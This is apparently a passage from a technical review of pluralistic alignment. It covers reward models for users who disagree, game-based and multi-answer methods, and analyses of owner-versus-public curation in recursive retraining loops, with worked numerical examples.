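The figures are the share of comparisons in which the model predicted the rater's choice. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. The overall gain of 21 points is too large to be chance, but the narrowing of the gap could be. The researchers kept a quarter of the raters for testing, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group, and a difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The pooled model was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than a coin toss. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute its failure to majority preferences outweighing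 minority ones, but their three groups were the same size. The experiment shows that incompatible preferences can spoil a pooled model even when no group outnumbers the others.

With real raters the gain was much smaller. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of Reddit post summaries by 21 paid raters and split the raters into two groups. The model trained on all the raters predicted 52.1% of choices, and the models trained on each group predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are barely better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence of how much grouping raters could help a good reward model. The result does suggest that tests with simulated raters, whose preferences fall neatly into groups, overstate how well the method would work in practice.

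### A model for each user

A personal reward model takes information about the user as an extra input, such as a learned summary of their tastes or a few of their past choices. In principle, it can then score the same output differently for each user. But it is still a single model trained on everyone's data, and most of that data comes from users with common tastes.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two preference datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In Personal-LLM, they counted the 15% of users with the least common tastes as the minority. In DSP, they assigned each user one of five types of preference. Three types, with 5% of users each, formed the minority, and the other two had 25% and 60%.

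| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personal (VPL) | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Personal (GPO) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personal (P-RLHF) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

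On DSP, the pooled model predicted minority users' choices much worse than chance, because it applied the majority's tastes to people who often wanted the opposite. Two of the three personal methods did no better overall than the pooled model, and on Personal-LLM both were worse than it at predicting minority users' choices.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, PAFO, first trains a personal reward model on everyone, then continues training copies of it on the minority groups' data alone. These copies predict minority choices very well (87% and 83%) but lose much of their accuracy for the majority. A single final model then learns to reproduce, for each comparison, the preference margin given by the model for that user's group. It needs group labels only during training. PAFO builds on P-RLHF, which had already achieved most of the improvement over pooling. PAFO added about 5 points for the minority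 without lowering accuracy for the majority. Giving minority data extra weight achieved nearly as much, but lowered accuracy for the DSP majority by two points compared with P-RLHF.

An accurate reward model does not help a user if training cannot reach the behavior it rewards. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave scripted users of simulated robots different preferences for speed, energy use or height. Each user had a reward model that predicted at least 90% of that user's choices. Conventional training served users who wanted slow movement fairly well. But satisfaction for a user who wanted a speed of 5 stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with eight times as much training. The untrained robot never moved that fast, so training had no such behavior to reinforce.

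Their solution first trains the robot for a user whose wishes it can already partly meet and saves the result. It then repeatedly picks the worst-served user whose wishes the robot can now partly meet, and starts training for that user from the saved version that suits them best. At the end, each user gets the saved version that their own reward model scores highest. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method, and training for 100 users took 1.6 hours, compared with 22 or more for the alternatives. When the researchers shuffled the order of users, satisfaction for the hardest cases fell sharply.

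Kim and Choi tested the method without human participants and have not yet tried it on language models. Language models probably have the same difficulty, because training on chosen outputs can only reinforce what a model already produces. A user with an unusual taste may never see a picture worth choosing, and a separate model trained only on that user's choices would have the same problem. Developers who check only the accuracy of their reward models would not notice this problem.

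### Protecting the worst-off group

When everyone must share one model, developers can train it to maximise the reward of whichever group gets least. Gölz and colleagues describe several methods that sort users into clusters, learn a reward model for each cluster and then maximise the lowest reward. In the A, B and C example, this raises group 2's reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the average from 1.4 to 1. Judging that trade requires a view of fairness, which choice data cannot supply. These methods can also treat careless or malicious raters as a neglected group, as can the method of Hashimoto and colleagues.

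Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. The range is wide where the data contains conflicting judgements and narrow where people agree. Developers can then train on the low end of the range, which penalises outputs that some people strongly reject, without knowing the groups.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the cautious version. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. When the researchers used the same model's average score instead,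 it preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the jailbreaks, so the benefit came from the caution. Caution makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger, but if users disagree because their tastes differ, the same rule would remove every style that some of them dislike, even if others love it.

### Games, and more than one answer

Unlike the others, game-based methods work directly with who prefers what, which helps, for example, when group preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the top answer in a pooled reward model then depends on which pairs people compared. A ranks first if nobody compared A with C, and B ranks first if nobody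 compared A with B. Nash learning produces all three answers equally often.

Pásztor and colleagues propose a turn-based game. One model gives an answer, and a second model takes it as input and produces one that users would tend to prefer. In the cycle, the second model responds to A with C and to C with B, so a user who keeps asking for another version soon sees all three. In tests on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the second model's answers beat those from RLHF and Nash learning.

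Letting users choose between answers can provide much of the benefit of personalisation. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, analysed a single model that gives k answers, from which the user picks one. They proved that the most such a model can guarantee is to win a share k/(k + 1) of comparisons against any rival that gives one answer, which is 80% for a grid of four. If the rival draws its answer from the same model, each of the k + 1 answers is equally likely to be the user's favourite, so the rival wins one time in k + 1. Nash learning can lose this benefit entirely. If a bare majority prefers one answer, a Nash-trained model gives that answer every time, so extra copies add nothing and the share stays near 50% however many the user sees.

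Cai and Zheng's remedy is a game with k + 1 players, in which a copy of the model scores when a user prefers its answer to all k of the others. Their result is a theorem, but they have no general proof that training will find the equilibrium when k is more than 1. The last row of the table above shows why variety is valuable. If a model makes A and B equally often, 94% of grids of four contain a given user's favourite, and both groups get 1.62 on average even though users sometimes pick the wrong picture. The platform doesn't need to know which group each user is in.

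A platform that knows something about its users can do better than Nash learning for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the distortion D(τ) in every group on a list at the same time, with one comparison per user. The groups may overlap, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of membership, too many to train separately. The method instead keeps one running solution per group and combines those that apply to each user. In groups whose members nearly all share a favourite, distortion approaches 1.

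The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the results on held-out ratings. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This is a modest gain on a small problem, but the utilities came from real people's ratings and did not have to be guessed from their choices. If group membership doesn't predict taste, the method's guarantee is no better than Nash learning's. The method also needs many users overall when some groups are small, because the error depends on how many people from each group have made a comparison.

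### The case for full personalisation

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop averaging users' preferences altogether, because an average reward describes a user who may not exist. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on a benchmark of personalised tasks, and argues that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off.

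The A, B and C example supports her, since separate models give every user the full reward of 2. But the example assumes that the platform already knows what each user wants. When Zhao and colleagues tested personal methods that had to learn this from uneven data, two of the three left users with rare tastes worse off than pooling did on one collection. With fewer than three votes per user, a personal model has to rely mostly on data from other people, which works best for users who resemble many others. Groups are a reasonable compromise for a platform with little data per person.

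Separating the groups also loses information. If group 1 sees only A, its choices can't show what its members think of B, including any who would have come to like it. Gârbacea acknowledges that filter bubbles, fixed values and manipulation are real risks, and proposes "bounded personalization", which would let style and emphasis vary while keeping the same safety rules for everyone.

Those rules would have to cover more than dangerous content. With personal reward models, users who do not choose flattery would be spared it, but the others would get flattery tailored more precisely to them. This is because separating users resolves the disagreements between them, but not the difference between what one person picks and what serves that person well.

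## November 2025: the platform and the public select in turn

The remedies for disagreement among users assume that the developer wants to serve them, but a company also has its own aims. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) models the loop as an interaction between two parties with different rewards: the owner, who selects what the model learns from, and the public, who select which outputs to keep and share. The researchers concluded that when the two want different things, the public can only choose within limits set by the owner's preferences. That conclusion depends on how strongly each side selects.

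### One round with two selectors

Write r_O for the owner's reward and r_P for the public's. Each round has four steps:

1. The owner selects items from a stock of training data, following the Luce rule with r_O.
2. The owner trains the model on the selected items.
3. The model generates new outputs, and the public selects some of them by the same rule with r_P.
4. The public's picks join the stock, and the next round starts from the larger stock.

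The public therefore influences what the model learns only indirectly, because the owner may select the public's picks in a later round. Both rewards stay fixed, and the public is treated as a single person with one set of tastes.

The long-run outcome depends on each side's favourites, meaning the outputs to which it gives its highest reward. The three results look like this for pictures of kinds A, B and C:

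| Relation between favourites | Owner's favourites | Public's favourites | What the model ends up producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A and C | A and C | A and C |
| Overlapping | A and C | B and C | C |
| Separate | A and C | B | Whichever of A and C the public prefers |

The first result extends what Ferbach and colleagues proved for a single selector, since both selections push in the same direction. In the second case, A and B disappear although each is as good as C for one of the parties. Falahati and colleagues call such outcomes the "lowest common denominator" and argue that designers should treat them as failures. The third result gives the owner power over the outcome, and the public has no influence if the owner has only one favourite.

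### Truthful reports and three conditions

The paper also treats the loop as a voting procedure. According to one of its theorems, neither side can raise the long-run average of its true reward by acting on a false one, whatever the other side does.

This follows if the third result is correct. An honest owner already gets its favourites, so it cannot do better by lying. The public can only choose among those favourites, and it gets the best of them by being honest. Social choice theorists call such a rule serial dictatorship. Like random dictatorship, it gives no one a reason to lie, because it never weighs one party's wishes against another's.

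The second theorem is an impossibility result. It holds that no "asymmetric sequential" procedure can meet three conditions together:

- **Influence parity:** the long-run outcome is the same whether the owner or the public selects first.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other mix of outputs would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
- **Uniqueness:** the outcome does not depend on the starting model or on how ties are broken.

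The paper's abstract describes the theorem with preserving diversity in place of Pareto optimality, but a Pareto optimal model need not be diverse. If A is the owner's only favourite, a model that produces only A is Pareto optimal, because any other mix would be worse for the owner. The theorem therefore does not show that diversity is incompatible with equal influence.

If "asymmetric" means that the order of selection affects the outcome, influence parity fails by definition, and the theorem doesn't need the other two conditions. The theorem is more informative if it also covers procedures in which the two sides take turns but are treated alike. A retraining loop can be such a procedure.

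### A picture that both sides like

The third result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of repeated selection. The following calculation is not from the paper and, like the earlier large-pool results, assumes that each new model copies its training data exactly.

Suppose first that the public's picks replace the stock in each round instead of joining it. Every output then has to pass both selections before it can influence the next round. Each selection multiplies the share of x by e to the power of its reward, so one round gives

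pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r_O(x) + r_P(x)) / Z

where Z again rescales the total to 1. This is the single-selector update with r_O + r_P in place of r. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest sum survive.

The following rewards separate this rule from the paper's:

| Kind of picture | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

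The sum of the owner's and the public's rewards is highest for C. If all three kinds start with equal shares, C makes up 58% of the output after one round, 79% after two and 91% after three. According to the third result, the model should instead end up producing only A, because the owner's only favourite is A and the public's is B. A would have given the owner a reward of 2 and the public nothing, whereas both sides end up with 1.5.

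The order of selection does not matter here, because multiplying by exp r_O and then by exp r_P gives the same result as the reverse. More generally, a repeating loop that starts with the owner is the same as one that starts with the public, except for one extra selection by the owner at the beginning. Falahati (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a master's thesis that develops the same model, argues that the order "plays a critical role" in the long run. It can matter if the first selection permanently removes some outputs or if the final outcome depends on the starting mix. Otherwise, a lasting advantage for the owner must have another source.

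The sum rule also comes close to meeting all three conditions of the impossibility theorem. It gives the same outcome whichever side selects first, and that outcome is Pareto optimal because a mix that was better for one side and no worse for the other would have a higher sum. Only uniqueness can fail, which is a milder problem than a built-in advantage for whoever selects first. If C were worth 1 to each side instead of 1.5, all three sums would be 2, the two selections would cancel out, and the model would keep its starting proportions indefinitely. Outputs missing from the starting model also stay missing, as with a single selector.

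### When old data stay in the stock

In the paper's version the public's picks join the stock and nothing leaves it. This slows the public's influence but does not change where the loop ends up. Let d(x) be the share of x in the stock. The owner's selection multiplies that share by exp r_O(x), up to rescaling, and the model reproduces the result. The public's selection then multiplies it by exp r_P(x). It follows that

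share of x among the added items = d(x) · exp(r_O(x) + r_P(x)) / (average of exp(r_O + r_P) over the stock)

Outputs with the highest sum are thus always more common among the additions than in the stock, so their share of the stock keeps growing. The growth slows because each batch of additions is a smaller part of the stock than the last.

The table shows the example starting with a stock of 1,000 pictures and adding 50 in each round. Falahati and colleagues used these sizes in their first experiment.

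| Rounds completed | C in the stock | A in the next model | C in the next model | B in the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 13 | 45% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 100 | 71% | 24% | 73% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 7% | 92% | 1% |

The owner dominates at first, but only temporarily, whereas the third result describes permanent dominance. The first model produces mostly A, and C takes 13 rounds to catch up. If a company releases a new model twice a year, 13 rounds take more than six years, so the early phase may be the only one that matters to its users.

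The owner can dominate permanently only by selecting more sharply than the public. Suppose the owner multiplies its rewards by a choice sharpness τ, while the public's sharpness stays at 1. The totals become 2τ for A and 1.5τ + 1.5 for C, so A wins if τ is above 3. At τ = 3, the owner picks A over C 82% of the time, as often as the public picks C over A. As τ grows without limit, the owner's reward decides the outcome and the public's reward only breaks ties. This limit is the paper's third result, which therefore describes an owner who always takes the best available items, not one who follows the ordinary Luce rule.

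The owner would also get its way if the public's picks never entered the stock, but then the public could not even choose among the owner's favourites.

### Circles and sentence lengths

Falahati and colleagues first tested their results with points in a plane. The owner and the public each favoured a circle of radius 1. A point inside the circle had a reward of 1, and a point outside had a reward of minus twice its distance from the edge. The stock began with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10. In each of 100 rounds, the owner picked 100 points, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to them, the model generated 200 new points, and the public picked 50 of these to add to the stock. By the end, the stock held 6,000 points, including the original 1,000.

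When the owner and the public favoured the same circle, the points gathered there and nearly all of them satisfied both. When the centres of their circles were 1.5 apart, the points gathered in the overlap. When the centres were 3 apart, the circles did not touch, and the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. The share of points that satisfied the owner stayed high, while the public's satisfaction was limited.

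All three outcomes match the paper's results, but they match the sum rule almost as well. In the first two cases, an output that is best for both sides must also have the highest sum. In the third, the point in the owner's circle that the public values most is the one nearest the public's circle. The owner values it at 1 and the public at −2, for a total of −1. By symmetry, the facing point on the edge of the public's circle also totals −1, and every other point totals less.

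Under the sum rule, the stock would therefore gather around both points. But the owner's selection favours the point on its own side by a factor of about 20, or about 400 if the researchers' temperature of 0.5 doubles the rewards, as it usually would. Since the model learns only from the owner's picks, nearly all its output would lie in the owner's circle under either rule. The experiment also offers no good compromise, because halfway between the circles each side's reward is −1, for a total of −2. A third circle that both sides liked almost as much as their own, like C in the example, would have tested the claim.

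The second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, and preferences about sentence length. The researchers began with 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The owner picked 1,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these in two passes. The model then generated 2,000 responses, and the public picked 1,000 of those. When both sides wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges overlapped, the average settled at around three to four words.

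When the ranges were separate, the average length first moved to three or four words and then rose slowly, ending at about four. Falahati and colleagues interpret this as the public refining the output within the owner's range. Whether that is right depends on the owner's range, which the paper describes in two ways. In the set-up, the owner prefers one to three words and the public five or six. In the results, the owner prefers three or four. If the range is three or four, the average ended at the longest length the owner likes, as the third result predicts. If it is one to three, the average ended above the owner's range, halfway between it and the public's.

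The paper also reports separate sentence lengths for the owner's training and the public's training. This suggests that the model also learned directly from the public's picks, rather than only from those the owner later selected. If so, the text experiment is closer to the version in which both selections multiply, which should produce a compromise. The experiment shows that a real language model responds to two conflicting selections within a few rounds, but not which side prevails.

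### Exaggeration

The claim about honesty also depends on the owner's dominance. Under the sum rule, either side can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the owner selects as if A were worth 4 to it instead of 2. The sums become 4 for A, 3 for C and 2 for B, so A takes over. The owner's true reward rises from 1.5 to 2, and the public's falls to 0. The public can do the same with B. The table gives the outcome and the true rewards, the owner's first:

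| | Public is honest | Public exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner is honest** | C (1.5 and 1.5) | B (0 and 2) |
| **Owner exaggerates** | A (2 and 0) | A and B equally (1 and 1) |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate, they lose the compromise they both like and do worse than if both had been honest.

Selecting for t rounds by the sum rule has the same effect as one RLHF run on the summed rewards with a penalty weight of 1/t. Related work on RLHF also finds that adding up rewards gives groups a reason to exaggerate. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) analyses training that maximises the sum of the rewards reported by several groups, minus a penalty like the one in RLHF. It shows that this training needs a payment rule to make honest reporting each group's best strategy.

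Under payments of this type, each party pays for the loss its report causes the others. In the example, if the owner had no say, the public would get B, which is worth 2 to it. An honest report from the owner leads to C, which is worth 0.5 less to the public, so the owner pays 0.5 and keeps a net benefit of 1. If the owner exaggerates and gets A, the public loses 2, so the owner pays 2 and has no net benefit. The scheme assumes that payments and rewards are measured on the same scale, and it seems unlikely that an image service would charge itself for filtering its own data.

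*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a looser standard of honesty, which allows each person who labels data to gain a small amount, ε, by misreporting. A service with millions of users probably comes close to this standard for each user, since one person's picks barely change the total. The owner alone has half of the say, so it has much more to gain by misreporting. It can also exaggerate easily, by filtering more strictly or more often, whereas the public would have to coordinate. Owners may therefore dominate in practice even under the sum rule, but because of their own decisions rather than the order in which the two sides select.

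Small pools limit how far exaggeration can go. Suppose that nearly all outputs are of one kind and that another kind appears occasionally. One side's selection can multiply the share of the rarer kind by at most the pool size K. If the other side rates that kind lower than the common one by an amount g, its selection multiplies the share by

K · exp(−g) / [exp(−g) + K − 1]

The two factors together exceed 1 only if g is less than the natural logarithm of K + 1, which is 1.10 for pairs and 1.61 for a grid of four. The public rates A 1.5 below C, so once C has taken over, an exaggerating owner could still replace it with A in a loop that uses grids of four, but not in one that uses pairs. Showing fewer candidates at a time protects each side from the other's strongest wishes, but it also slows improvements that both want.

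### Hard filters and weighted scores

The third result fits systems in which the owner applies a fixed cut-off, such as Schuhmann's aesthetic filter. Such a filter selects as sharply as possible, but it treats everything above the cut-off as equally good, so the public's choices determine which of the remaining images become common. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the owner sets the cut-off. In the example, a filter that removes everything worth less than 1.8 to the owner leaves only A. If the cut-off is 1, both A and C pass, and the public's choices move the model to C.

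The web also resembles the paper's growing stock, because people post the generated pictures they like and these are added to everything posted before. Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B already contained generated pictures. A company that filters such a collection and trains on it carries out the first two steps of the paper's round, and its users carry out the rest when they post the new model's pictures. The old human-made material slows the change, as the first 1,000 pictures do in the example.

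A company that scores its users' picks with a reward model and trains only on those that score well is closer to the version with multiplied selections, provided it does not keep reusing old data. Both the users and the company must then approve each picture in every round. If the company instead draws from the picks at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, the sum rule describes the result. If it keeps only the highest-scoring outputs, as Meta's researchers did for Llama 2, its preferences come first again.

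Other systems add the two sides' rewards openly, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings and Meta's researchers did with hearts. Nobody selects first, and the weights determine how much each side counts. With a weight of w on the owner's reward and 1 − w on the public's, C has the highest combined reward in the example when w is between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range, one side gets its favourite and the other gets nothing.

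In a later paper, Falahati and colleagues observe that many RLHF pipelines apply their objectives in sequence or choose between them at random. Applying them in sequence multiplies the curation weights, as in the sum rule, while choosing at random averages them, which can keep several kinds of output in the model.

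## November 2025 to May 2026: users who disagree, as noise or as lasting groups

On an image service, the person who typed the prompt picks an image, and someone else makes the next pick. Two papers extend the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues to users who disagree. One treats disagreement as random variation around a common reward, and the loop still ends with only the best kind of output. The other sorts users into lasting groups, and several kinds of output can survive.

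### Disagreement as random variation

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, by Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), adds a random adjustment ε to the reward of every candidate before the user picks by the Luce rule. The adjustment stands for people's passing moods as well as for differences in taste between them. With a very large pool, the outcome depends only on

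Q(x) = exp r(x) · (average of exp ε for output x)

and one round without reference data gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Q(x) / (average of Q over the model's outputs)

If ε varies in the same way for every output, the average of exp ε is a constant and cancels, so the loop ends where it would have without disagreement. Zhao, Fu and Pham worked out four cases, depending on the size of the pool and on whether each round includes reference data. "Stable" in the table means that a small error in the rewards changes the outputs only a little, however long the loop runs.

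| | No reference data | Reference share α above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool | Only the outputs with the highest Q survive; unstable | Settles and is stable if α exceeds 1 − 1/K |
| Very large pool | Only the outputs with the highest Q survive; unstable | Settles at a known mix under a mild condition; stable under a somewhat stronger one |

The instability comes from near-ties in reward. If one kind of picture has reward 2 and another has 1.99, the loop ends with only the first. An error that adds 0.02 to the second reward makes it end with only the second instead. Zhao, Fu and Pham proved that an error of any size can replace the entire output, provided that some outputs are close enough to the best. This result describes the end of the process, which may take many rounds to reach. With a difference of 0.01 and large pools, two kinds that start equally common need about 460 rounds to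 reach a ratio of 100 to 1.

Enough reference data prevents such reversals. If changing a fraction d of one model's outputs would give them the same mix as another model's, then two pools of K candidates, one from each model, differ with probability at most K · d, and so do the picks. Both models train on the same reference data, which makes up a share α of their training data, so after one round they differ by at most K(1 − α) · d. The difference shrinks every round if α is more than 1 − 1/K, which is half for pairs and three quarters for a grid of four.

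With a grid of four and α = 0.9, the distance to the final mix falls by at least 60% per round, and an error of 0.1 in the rewards can shift at most 1.7% of the output. At α = 0.8, the same error could shift up to 10%. Ferbach and colleagues had needed the same condition to limit how far the model moves from its reference data, but had not shown that the loop settles.

Whether finite pools settle at lower values of α is an open question. The result for very large pools suggests that they might, because there any positive α is enough if the reference data contains some of the best outputs. The final mix is

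p(x) = α · p_ref(x) / [1 − (1 − α) · Q(x)/c]

where c is the average of Q in that mix. With group 1 as the only users and α = 0.5, the formula gives the 58.9% share of A in the earlier table.

### How a divisive picture gains

Users may disagree more about some outputs than others. Suppose everyone values a landscape at 1, while half of users value an abstract painting at 2 and half at 0. The average reward is 1 for both, but Q is 2.72 for the landscape and (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19 for the abstract. With large pools, the ratio of the abstract's share to the landscape's therefore grows by a factor of 1.54 every round, and the abstract takes over completely. The landscape would need a reward of 1.43 from everyone to keep up.

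Pool size strongly affects which pictures win. In a pair, the abstract beats the landscape 73% of the time with the half of users who love it and 27% with the half who don't. The average is 50%, so neither picture gains. In a grid with three landscapes, the abstract wins 48% of the time with the first half of users and 11% with the second. The average is 29%, above the 25% that an equal candidate would get. Because an ordinary picture wins only a quarter of such grids, being disliked can lower its win rate by less than being loved can raise it.

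The A, B and C example shows the same effect. Group 1 makes up 70% of users and values A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1, while group 2 values them at 0, 2 and 1. If these differences count as random variation, Q is 5.47 for A, 2.92 for B and 2.72 for C. A still takes over, but B outlasts C even though B's average reward is 0.6 and C's is 1.

This approach cannot represent a user's lasting tastes, because Zhao, Fu and Pham draw the adjustment separately for each candidate in a pool. A user who loves one abstract picture is therefore no more likely to love the next one.

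### Disagreement between lasting groups

Falahati and colleagues, in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (May 2026), let one reward function judge the whole pool. For each pick, chance decides which of two groups supplies the selector. If the groups make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the selectors, a round with large pools gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [w₁ · exp r₁(x)/M₁ + w₂ · exp r₂(x)/M₂]

where M₁ is the average of exp r₁ over the model's outputs and M₂ is the average of exp r₂. In the same notation, the random-variation model gives

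pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [w₁ · exp r₁(x) + w₂ · exp r₂(x)] / [w₁ · M₁ + w₂ · M₂]

The first equation divides each group's reactions by that group's own average, and the second divides them all by a common average. In the first, group 2 makes 30% of the picks however badly the model serves it. As B becomes rarer, M₂ falls, and each B that still appears gets more of group 2's picks. This slows B's decline, an effect the second equation lacks.

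A platform that trains directly on its users' picks follows the first equation even if it doesn't know which users belong to which group. A platform that first fits a pooled reward model and then selects by its scores loses this protection. The equation also has the same form as Wei and Zhang's equation for hostile picks, so picks from a minority and picks from saboteurs are mathematically equivalent.

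Falahati and colleagues proved that the final shares stay close to the group sizes if each group dislikes the other's favourites enough. Suppose that group 1 values group 2's favourites at Δ₁ less than its own, that Δ₂ is the corresponding gap for group 2, and that rewards are constant within each set of favourites. The "leakage factors" are κ₁ = exp(−Δ₁) and κ₂ = exp(−Δ₂). They limit how much each group's picks reinforce the other group's favourites. If everything else dies out, and the final share a of group 1's favourites settles strictly between 0 and 1, then

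(w₁ − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ w₁/(1 − κ₂)

In the example, both gaps are 2 and both factors are 0.135, so A must end up with between 65% and 81% of the output. As the gaps grow, both limits approach 70%. The paper also shows that neither group's favourites disappear if each group's share exceeds the relevant leakage factor.

The paper interprets the result as a Nash bargain, a standard way of dividing gains between parties that start from a fallback position. Each group's fallback is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. Along the line between "all A" and "all B", each group's gain is proportional to the share of its own favourite. The weighted product of the gains is therefore proportional to a^w₁ · (1 − a)^w₂, which is highest at a = w₁.

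This result covers only mixtures of two fixed sets of favourites, so it leaves out compromises such as C. The loop reaches the exact bargain only when leakage vanishes. Because the fallback is harsh, a minority can do well by this measure and still be worse off than it was before the loop began.

### The example solved

The bounds leave a range of 16 percentage points, but the example has an exact solution. The following calculation is not from the paper. Once the loop has settled, every surviving kind must have a multiplier of exactly 1. If A and B survive, then

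w₁ · e²/M₁ + w₂/M₂ = 1

w₁/M₁ + w₂ · e²/M₂ = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that w₁/M₁ and w₂/M₂ are equal, so both are 1/(e² + 1) = 0.119. Therefore M₁ = 0.7 × 8.39 = 5.87. Since M₁ is also 7.39 times A's share plus B's share, A ends up with 76.3% and B with 23.7%. C's multiplier is then e × (0.119 + 0.119) = 0.65, so C loses about a third of its remaining share every round and disappears.

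| Rounds completed | A | C | B | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 49.3% | 24.5% | 26.3% | 4.57 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 67.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% | 5.50 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 73.5% | 4.9% | 21.6% | 5.78 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 76.1% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Limit | 76.3% | 0% | 23.7% | 5.87 | 2.52 |

B declines for four rounds and then partly recovers. Selecting by the average reward of all users would leave only A. Group 2 is better off than it would be under that rule, but worse off than at the start, when M₂ was 3.70.

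The same equations give B's final share for any size of group 2:

share of B = [w₂ · (e² + 1) − 1] / (e² − 1)

This is positive only if w₂ is more than 1/(e² + 1), or 11.9%. If the minority is smaller than that, its favourite disappears and the loop ends with A alone. The threshold is also the probability that a user who sees one A and one B picks the one they like less. Stronger tastes lower it, because majority users then pick B by chance less often. The next table varies the gap between a user's favourite and the other group's favourite, with C halfway between them.

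| Gap in reward | Smallest group whose favourite survives | Final share of B when group 2 is 30% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 23.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 29.3% |

A better compromise changes the outcome abruptly. If C is worth 1.5 to both groups instead of 1, the loop ends with 44% A, 56% C and no B. The switch happens when C's value passes 1.43, the same figure that the landscape needed against the abstract. At that point, the final mix jumps from 76% A and 24% B to about 53% A and 47% C, so a tiny increase in how much people like C removes the minority's favourite. From 1.70 upwards, only C remains.

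Falahati and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that everything outside the two sets of favourites shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. They recommend treating a compromise that breaks this assumption as a third set of favourites. That is reasonable, but the exact solution shows that, in an example where each group gets nothing from the other's favourite, a compromise has to be worth nearly three quarters as much to each group as its own favourite before it matters.

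### The loop as an investment rule

These outcomes follow from an algorithm that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1984, in *An Algorithm for Maximizing Expected Log Investment Return*. The connection and the derivation below are not from Falahati and colleagues. Cover's investor splits money among several stocks without knowing which of several market outcomes will occur. To find the best split, the investor repeatedly multiplies each stock's share by

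average over outcomes of (the stock's return / the whole portfolio's return)

Read "kind of picture" for "stock", "group of users" for "market outcome" and exp rᵢ(x) for the return of stock x in outcome i. The portfolio's return in outcome i is then Mᵢ, and the rule is identical to a round of the loop with large pools. Cover's algorithm maximises the expected logarithm of the return, so the loop maximises

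F = w₁ · log M₁ + w₂ · log M₂

B survives for the same reason an investor keeps a stock that does well only in a rare crisis. Without it, the result in that case would be so poor that the logarithm would penalise it heavily.

The proof that F never falls has three steps. Let sᵢ(x) = pₜ(x) · exp rᵢ(x)/Mᵢ be the share of x among group i's picks.

1. After a round, Mᵢ has grown by a factor equal to the average of pₜ₊₁(x)/pₜ(x), weighted by sᵢ(x).
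2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The increase in log Mᵢ is therefore at least the sum of sᵢ(x) · log[pₜ₊₁(x)/pₜ(x)] over all x.
3. Weighting the groups by size and adding them up turns sᵢ(x) into pₜ₊₁(x), the new model's share. The total increase in F is thus at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one.

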